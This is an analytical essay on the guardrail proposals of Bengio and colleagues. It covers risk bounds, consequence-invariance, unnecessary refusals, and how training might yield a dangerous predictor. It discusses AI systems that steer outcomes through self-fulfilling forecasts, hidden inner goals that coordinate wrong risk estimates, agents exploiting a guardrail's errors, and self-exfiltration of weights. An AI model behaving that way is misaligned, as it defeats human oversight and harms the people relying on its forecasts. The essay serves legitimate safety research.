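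- **True theory:** This guardrail cheats by using the hidden list. It had almost no explosions when the limit was low, but many at a limit of 0.1. If every pull had a 10% risk, 93% of full-length episodes would end in an explosion.
- **Posterior predictive:** This had no explosions at low limits and frequent ones at higher limits, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- **Largest product:** This was very cautious, although the data were not independent, as its proof requires.
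- **Most pessimistic theory on the list:** With α near 0, this blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the posterior predictive, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The experiment therefore does not show that pessimism works better than averaging. The formal guarantee also covers little at practical settings, because each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024 and a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005.

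In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random and explosions did not end the episode. Overall, the list's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

### When the posterior is approximate

Both proofs use the exact posterior to show that the true theory keeps enough weight. They also assume that the guardrail can search every theory and that each theory's own probability of harm is calculated correctly. The slot machine met all these conditions.

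Small errors in the weights need only a modest correction. Suppose a network's weight for every theory is within a factor k of the posterior's. With independent data, the chosen theory's probability of harm could be too low by a factor of up to k², so the guardrail has to divide its limit by k². If k is 1.22, as in the earlier trajectory balance example, the limit drops from 0.05 to 0.034. With dependent data, dividing α by k is enough.

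No such correction works for a theory the network has missed. If the network gives C zero weight, no positive α puts C on the list. In his 2024 post, Bengio suggested searching for theories assuming that harm occurs. In the pesticide example, this would raise the chance of sampling B from 9% to 60% and C from 1% to 20%. But as he noted, a theory missing from the network's posterior is also missing from this search, because the same network supplies both. A mathematical proof that no plausible theory predicts harm above the limit would avoid this problem, and he called it a better option.

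Bengio and colleagues say that compiling the list of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior, and that a full theory of the world would generally be too large to handle this way. They left open how to correct for a network's errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit those errors. *Safety from Honesty* answers the first question with conservative margins and abstention.

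### Would an ensemble do as well?

Ordinary networks often fail to account for every plausible hypothesis. In one case, researchers trained an agent on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. "Get the coin" and "go right" explained the training rewards equally well, but the agent acted only on the second. Training an *ensemble* of several networks and comparing their answers may not help if they all learn the same shortcut.

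Sceptics doubt that a Bayesian posterior would do better. If its prior favours the same functions that ordinary training favours, most of its weight will go to networks with the same shortcut, and it will behave like a very large ensemble. If a different prior would fix the problem, developers could try to push ordinary networks towards it. Sceptics think the hard part is building interpretable predictors, and that an ensemble of those would provide most of the benefit.

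One reply is that an ensemble might have to be very large. Even if each network were an exact random draw from the posterior over the pesticide theories, none of five networks would represent B 62% of the time, and none would represent C 95% of the time. A network trained to represent the whole posterior could report the weight of a named theory or search for theories that predict harm. Its prior might also be easier to inspect and change, and guarantees might be easier to prove.

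These replies identify a clear use for a posterior that a small ensemble can't serve, but they assume that the network has learned the posterior well enough to include the unlikely theories. The tests on coins and symbol sequences support that assumption only for small problems with a known prior. The advantage is hypothetical until someone compares the two methods on a problem where a dangerous theory is plausible but easy to miss.

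A guardrail can consider a million theories and still allow an action if the theories agree that it is safe. They may agree on this while differing in countless other details, just as every order of a shuffled deck of cards has four aces, even though each order has a probability of only about 10⁻⁶⁸. A guardrail may therefore need to consider only the parts of a theory that bear on harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest deriving bounds for such partial theories, but have not done so.

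### The cost of abstaining

A limit on risk implies a judgement about how much worse it is to cause harm than to withhold a harmless answer. Releasing answers with a risk below 0.05 makes sense if causing harm is 19 times as bad. Lowering the cut-off to 0.03 to allow for error has the same effect as treating harm as about 32 times as bad. The system then withholds more harmless answers, which may be acceptable when the harm would be catastrophic but could make it useless for everyday questions.

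Most refusals may also be mistakes if real danger is rare. Suppose ten out of 10,000 proposed actions are over the limit. A guardrail that catches all ten but also blocks 5% of the others makes about 50 unnecessary refusals for every correct one, and people may start to override it. More computation on borderline cases would help avoid unnecessary refusals. If it reduced the error bound for a query from 0.02 to 0.002, the cut-off could rise from 0.03 to 0.048. *Safety from Honesty* suggests training an estimator of the guardrail's error so that the cut-off can adapt in this way.

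A guardrail that checks programs and lets no dangerous one through must also block some safe ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program and no others, provided that danger depends on what a program does and that some, but not all, programs are dangerous. The theorem does not give the number of safe programs blocked, which could be small in practice.

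Caution can also prevent a guardrail from learning that an action is safe. A simple theory might predict that an untried action is fatal and match the true theory on everything else. If the guardrail therefore blocks the action, the agent may never get the evidence that would refute the theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which could provide that evidence without the agent taking the risk.

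Withholding an answer can also cause harm. A doctor who asks about a possible drug overdose may need an answer within minutes. *Safety from Honesty* assumes that withholding causes no harm, and says that other cases need a separate analysis. Refusing the next command may not be enough when an agent is already acting. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines an agent's *safe set* as the situations from which some course of action can still avoid harm indefinitely. A car travelling too fast to stop before a wall has left that set, and blocking the driver's next command will not prevent the crash. The guardrail has to act while the car can still stop, and it must be able to apply the brakes.

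## Estimating the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor

A margin helps only if the developer knows how large the predictor's errors can be. Otherwise, the developer can't rule out that training has picked a near-optimal predictor whose errors repeatedly let harmful answers through. In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues accept that such predictors exist but argue that training is very unlikely to find one. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that it does.

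In their 2025 safety case, Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing power would bring a system closer to the single optimum, but they left open what the system might do before reaching it. The theorem fills this gap with a bound that applies at every step of training.

### What counts as dangerous

The designer starts by naming a harmful event H, for example that the AI system has copied its own weights to an outside server. Bengio and colleagues then compare two ways of running the system. In one, the predictor answers every query except those that the guardrail blocks. In the other, it never answers anything. The exact posterior gives H a probability in each case, and the predictor's *residual risk* is the difference in log-odds,

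a(Q) = log-odds of H with the guarded predictor − log-odds of H with no answers,

or zero if the difference is negative. A predictor is *dangerous* if a(Q) is above a limit, A_safe, that the designer sets. Suppose H has a probability of one in a million when the system never answers, and A_safe is 2.3. The predictor is then dangerous if using it raises that probability above about one in 100,000.

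The definition covers the whole period of use, so many small increases can make a predictor dangerous even if no single answer does. It leaves out harm that the posterior does not predict, and the argument excludes deliberate misuse of an honest predictor. Bengio and colleagues say that a description of harm that could withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher description is enough here, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis.

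To keep log-odds finite, the paper raises any probability below a small floor to that floor. The floor has to be lower than every risk that matters. With a floor of one in 10,000, a rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 would count as no change.

### The bound and its proof

Training starts from random weights, and almost every random network is a bad predictor. Bengio and colleagues therefore sort predictors into *loss bands*, narrow intervals of the objective J, and compare only predictors in the same band. Some fraction of the randomly initialised predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training can change the fractions, and C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which any band's fraction exceeds its starting value at any step.

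Some invented figures show how the two numbers combine.

| Loss band | Dangerous fraction at the start | Dangerous fraction after training | Share of trained predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Middle | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Low | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

Here R_shell is one in a million, the value for the middle band. Training raises the low band's fraction by a factor of 20, the most in any band, so C_bad is 20 if no earlier step had a larger factor. The bound is their product, 20 in a million, or one in 50,000. The actual probability of a dangerous predictor is about one in 100,000.

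The proof is short. Write Pr_t for probabilities over training runs stopped at step t. Then

Pr_t(dangerous) = Σ Pr_t(band) × Pr_t(dangerous | band) ≤ Σ Pr_t(band) × C_bad × R_shell = C_bad × R_shell,

where the sums run over the bands. The inequality holds because training multiplies each starting fraction by at most C_bad, and no starting fraction exceeds R_shell. The last step holds because the shares of the bands add up to 1.

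Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once one grants the condition on C_bad. The same algebra would apply to a system that someone trained to cause harm, but C_bad would then be enormous. Even a tiny R_shell does not guarantee a negligible bound. If R_shell is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ and C_bad is 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁸, the bound is 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly, so the safety case depends on arguments that their product is small.

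The theorem also requires that training never reach a predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. Many networks start with some weights at exactly zero, which can violate this condition, but adding a little normally distributed noise to every starting weight would usually fix it.

### Training without feedback from the world

The argument for a small C_bad begins with consequence-invariance, the rule that training may not favour a predictor because of the effects of its answers. The rule applies to the objective, to each weight update and to any choice among saved versions of the network. For example, a developer may not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts come true most often. As in the bank example, that version might steer the world towards outcomes that are easy to forecast. Heitzig gives a preference for predictable worlds as an example of a hidden goal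 that could emerge.

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains why banning actual feedback is not enough. A network that models the world could predict that slanted forecasts would persuade engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce its future errors. Training must not reward such anticipated gains either.

The predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, because training scores those answers only on how close they are to the posterior's. Observations made after deployment can also enter the dataset for a later training run. But the ban covers only signals inside the training procedure, so people can still select for consequences between runs, as a company does when it keeps whichever design sold best.

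The paper also gives a formal version of the rule. A *shuffle*, σ, pairs each possible world with another that has the same past, in such a way that every event keeps its prior probability. It might exchange heads and tails for every fair coin that anyone tosses after the predictor goes into use. A predictor is consequence-invariant if shuffling a query never changes the answer:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

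The exact posterior has this property. The dataset belongs to the past, so σ leaves it alone, and σ preserves the prior, so

P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σx and σy and D_n) / P_0(σx and D_n) = P_0(x and y and D_n) / P_0(x and D_n) = P_n(y | x).

An objective is invariant if it gives every predictor the same value before and after a shuffle. Suppose an objective ranks one of two equally accurate predictors above the other because using it makes event E₁ more likely than E₂, although both events have the same prior probability. A shuffle that exchanges the two events should reverse this ranking. Shuffles don't change an invariant objective's rankings, so it cannot rank predictors on this basis.

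Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rule with a random walk. A marker starts at 0 and repeatedly moves one step left or right. Before each step, a predictor announces the probability that the marker will move right, and if the announced value is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the actual probability. The predictor could therefore steer the marker toward +5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +5, 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and 1/2 at +5 itself. In the long run, the marker would spend about 93% of its time within two steps of +5, and every announcement would be accurate.

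The shuffle that swaps left and right requires the pull at each position to be equal and opposite to the pull at the mirror position. This rules out the steering predictor, which pulls right with the same strength at −2 and +2.

The protection has limits, as the paper states. The mirror leaves 0 in place, so an invariant predictor can still steer the marker towards 0. It can also pull the marker towards +5 from the right half of the line and towards −5 from the left half. If +5 is harmful, the symmetry guarantees only that the marker is as likely to end up near −5, so the chance of harm can still approach one half. More symmetry gives more protection. If the marker moves around a ring of 100 positions from a uniformly random starting point, a predictor that is invariant under shuffles exchanging any position with any other cannot give any position more than a 1% chance.

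The protection against a real harm therefore depends on how many equally probable counterparts of that harm the query language can describe. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this question. Counterparts are easy to find for a position on a ring, but it is hard to say what would count as a counterpart of an AI system's escape from human oversight.

Bengio and colleagues apply the formal rule to training rather than to each predictor, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Under the rule, each update must treat a predictor and its shuffled version alike. They suggest that giving a query and its shuffled version equal weight would ensure this. Equal weighting can make the objective symmetric, but gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters, and its effect depends on how events are worded. Describing a shuffled event may take a much longer sentence,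 and networks learn about long and short sentences at different rates. Ordinary training therefore probably breaks the formal rule even when it uses no feedback. Bengio and colleagues concede that the rule is strong and may need relaxing, and they leave its exact relation to the plain ban for later work.

### What training favours by accident

Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a small C_bad, though the proof of the bound does not use it. Without feedback from consequences, training does not directly favor dangerous predictors. But training can still make rare patterns common for reasons unrelated to consequences.

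The earlier two-weight network has log-odds of a + b for a trained query and a − b for a query that training ignores. Both weights start as random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Among starting networks that answer the trained query correctly, about 2.3% give the ignored query a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, shrinks the difference between a and b until nearly all trained networks give it a probability in that range. With 100 such pairs of weights, the fraction of networks that do this for all 100 ignored queries rises from about 10⁻¹⁶⁵ before training to nearly 1 after it. The result is much the same if training includes those queries but counts them too little to outweigh the decay.

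A pattern of answering near 0.5 would do no harm in a guardrail, because such answers are cautious. Bengio and colleagues expect any overlap between the patterns that training favours and dangerous ones to be accidental, and they think a large overlap is unlikely. This is plausible for a pattern as specific as plotting against human oversight, but less plausible for a general tendency to underestimate unfamiliar risks, which a network could learn from mostly harmless examples.

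Noise might weaken accidental preferences. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that injecting noise into training was one of the properties that could secure the guarantee. The paper makes a weaker claim, that noise may reduce C_bad, and says the effect needs both theoretical and experimental study.

### How rare dangerous predictors are

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio compared this to the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good, a player who makes about 100 random moves finds a winning sequence with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

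The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration. It depends almost entirely on an assumption of independence, which the theorem does not make. The fraction is 0.01 if a single false belief, such as the belief that a chatbot's flattery does no lasting damage, causes all 10,000 errors, but 10⁻²⁰ if ten independent beliefs each cause 1,000 errors.

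Even a rare shared cause of errors dominates the calculation. Suppose one predictor in a million has the false belief, and errors are otherwise independent. The belief accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the probability of each error, but it raises the fraction of predictors that are dangerous to one in a million.

Errors on different queries are likely to share causes, because a network's shared weights can spread one mistake to many queries. The design of Scientist AI encourages this sharing by requiring predictions about the future to reuse causal mechanisms learned from the past. Similarly, a strong Go player finds 100 good moves through one skill rather than 100 separate strokes of luck.

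Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic error favouring H would still have to be rare within its loss band. They also expect it to conflict with the predictor's answers to paraphrased, implied and contradictory statements, and the objective penalises such conflicts. However, a coherent but false theory of how people come to harm would avoid most of them.

Even if the errors are independent, an AI agent that searches for them can exploit them in a coordinated way. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the completely adversarial case is "hopeless", because there is always a way around an imperfect guardrail. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent does not learn to exploit the guardrail's weak points. LawZero cannot do this for its first planned product, a guardrail for models that other companies train.

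### The geometry of errors

An appendix to the paper replaces independent errors with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space of d dimensions, roughly one for each query. Harm depends on m of those dimensions, and a predictor counts as dangerous if they contain at least a share v of its squared error. If all directions are equally likely, the average share is m/d. For a larger v, the probability of reaching it is at most

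exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))]), with b = m/d.

With 100 harmful dimensions out of 10,000 and v = 0.05, this bound is about 10⁻⁹⁰. With one harmful dimension out of 100 and the same v, the bound is 0.13 and the exact probability is about 0.025. Harmful dimensions make up 1% of the space in both cases, but the results differ because errors can vary in more independent ways in the larger space. Nobody knows how many independent ways errors can vary in a large network with shared weights.

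The formula also assumes that errors are equally large in every dimension. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, but one harmful dimension has, on average, as much squared error as all the others combined. More than 80% of predictors then exceed the threshold of 0.05, even with 10,000 dimensions. Bengio and colleagues warn that their estimate weakens if harmful errors lie along directions that barely change the loss.

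Errors about rare harms lie along such directions. Suppose each of the 10,000 chatbot messages raises the risk of H from one in a million to one in 100,000, and the predictor misses the rise every time. One miss adds 0.000014 nats to the total KL divergence, so all 10,000 add 0.14 nats, about as much as reporting a single 5% risk as 0.1%. If the increases in risk add up, they total about 9%. A dangerous predictor of this kind can have almost the same loss as a safe one.

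Many patterns of error may also cause the same harm, so the appendix sums the bound over all of them. At 10⁻⁹⁰ per pattern, 10⁸⁰ patterns would give a total of 10⁻¹⁰. But if errors in any 100 of the 10,000 dimensions could cause the harm, there are about 10²⁴² patterns and the bound is useless. The true fraction would then be close to 1, because the 100 largest errors usually account for about 8% of the squared total. Real harms must require more specific errors than this, but the paper does not estimate the number of patterns for any of them.

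The full bound in the appendix has two more factors. One corrects for starting weights that make dangerous patterns more common than they are among random directions. The other is the most that selecting predictors by any quantity available to the training program, such as a gradient, could raise the dangerous fraction. This worst case may be too strict to be useful. For example, errors on harm queries could identify a dangerous predictor almost perfectly, but training would use them to correct it. Bengio and colleagues note that safety depends on the average effect of training on dangerous predictors, which is less than the worst case.

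### Hidden goals and unreported knowledge

An *inner optimiser* is a search process with its own goal that arises inside a network during training for something else. A predictor has to model people and companies that make plans, so it needs some machinery for planning, and that machinery could shape its answers.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound counts dangerous predictors whatever the cause of their errors. They argue that an inner optimiser would either show up in the system's explanations or have to keep up a coordinated pattern of wrong risk estimates, which they expect to be rare and to raise the loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a plan harder to carry out over time.

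Inner optimisers fall under the definition, but they are not necessarily rare. A single goal stored in the weights can coordinate thousands of errors without any memory, because the same weights answer every query. As the chatbot example showed, these errors need not raise the loss much. If each extra bit of description halves a network's frequency, and a hidden goal takes 100 bits to specify, the fraction of networks with such a goal is about 10⁻³⁰. This is still tiny, but it is far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and an accidental preference as strong as the one in the weight-decay example would outweigh that rarity.

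A network might also contain information that its answers leave out. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio said in his talk that his approach does not fully solve it. He relies instead on epistemic caution, meaning that the predictor may leave out something it could have worked out, but in the limit it will not be confidently wrong. A guardrail can handle these omissions by treating "unknown" as unsafe, but the concern here is networks that stop short of the limit.

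When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio pointed to the meaning of the unobserved statements in the system's explanations. The meaning of a statement about harm might drift during training until the network uses it for something slightly different. He has arguments that this should not happen but could not rule it out, and he suggested checking the system's use of language against that of an ordinary language model. The 2026 paper argues that only drift that favours H is dangerous, and that such drift is rare. But a change in what the network treats as harm would affect every harm query at once, so its probability is that of one error, not of 10,000 separate errors.

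### Whether the exact posterior is safe

The argument also requires the exact posterior to be safe behind its own guardrail, meaning that a(P_n) is at most A_safe. Bengio and colleagues list this as a separate assumption because checking answers one at a time does not ensure it. For example, if the guardrail allows any answer that less than doubles the odds of H, twenty answers that each nearly double the odds could raise them from one in a million to about even.

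One remedy is to divide a fixed budget among the answers. If increases in log-odds add up, keeping the total rise in the odds below tenfold over 100 answers means each answer may raise them by at most 2.3%. The paper suggests such budgets but leaves open how the increases combine in a real deployment.

R_shell can be small only if the posterior is safe, although the theorem does not formally require a safe posterior. Predictors in the lowest loss bands give nearly the same answers as the posterior on most queries, so if the posterior is well above the limit, most of these predictors probably are too. R_shell is then close to 1, and further training makes a dangerous predictor more likely.

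This check would not detect the manipulative hypotheses in the malign-prior argument, because the posterior is both the training target and the standard for which predictors count as dangerous. If those hypotheses dominated the posterior, a predictor that matched it exactly would count as safe.

### The limit of unlimited training

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. As training continues, the predictor's outputs approach the posterior's, so the guardrail's decisions approach those it would make with the exact posterior. The predictor's residual risk therefore approaches a(P_n), which they assume is within the limit.

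A predictor's answers can converge to the posterior while the guardrail's decisions stay wrong, because the guardrail has a sharp threshold. Suppose it withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of H by 0.7 or more, and that ten answers would each raise them by exactly 0.7 according to the posterior. With the exact posterior, the guardrail withholds all ten and the residual risk is zero. Now suppose that after t steps of training the predictor estimates each increase as 0.7 − 1/t. Its estimates converge to the right value but stay below the threshold, so the guardrail releases all ten answers however long training lasts. If the increases add up, the odds of H rise by a factor of about 1,100.

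An exact tie is unlikely, and the designer can rule it out with probability 1 by drawing the threshold at random from a small interval. With finitely many queries and no ties, every decision eventually matches the one based on the exact posterior. The designer can instead use a slightly stricter threshold for the trained predictor, if withholding more answers never adds risk.

The released numbers can cause the same problem. In the bank example, an announced failure probability of 0.499 keeps depositors calm and 0.5 starts a run, so a tiny error in the announcement can have a large effect. The result also requires the answers to converge on every query that matters, whereas the assumption behind epistemic caution allows the answers to a shrinking share of queries to stay wrong. Extra conditions can close these gaps, but the result still doesn't show how much training is enough.

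### Testing the two factors

Bengio and colleagues propose repeated training runs. Finding many dangerous predictors in one loss band would be strong evidence against the bound, but finding none would establish little. As with the audit of a guardrail's answers, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases, and here each case is a whole training run.

Trained predictors also show only the combined effect of the two factors. To estimate R_shell separately, a developer needs random networks that have low loss without training, and these are almost impossible to find. If a random network had one chance in ten of being roughly right on each of 1,000 independent queries, its chance of being roughly right on all of them would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

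The paper points to methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level, with loss in place of energy. It also suggests *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which adds noise to gradient descent so that it keeps moving among low-loss networks instead of settling on one. Such methods can miss a small, isolated group of dangerous networks. Bengio and colleagues accept that sampling alone can show that R_shell isn't small but can't guarantee that it is.

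Another proposed check for the effect of training within a band is to test whether gradients, the curvature of the loss or the optimiser's internal state predict which networks are dangerous. If any of these predicts it well, training might be favouring dangerous networks by accident.

All these tests require a way to recognise a dangerous predictor, but the definition uses the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for the real world. Testers would have to use a substitute, such as their own judgement of harm. But on a problem as small as the exploding slot machine, a program could compute the exact posterior and measure the residual risk of any trained guardrail. Researchers could train thousands of small networks on versions of the game in which an explosion takes two, five or ten wrong approvals. As the number of required errors grows, the dangerous fraction should fall steeply if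 the networks' errors are independent and level off if they share a cause.
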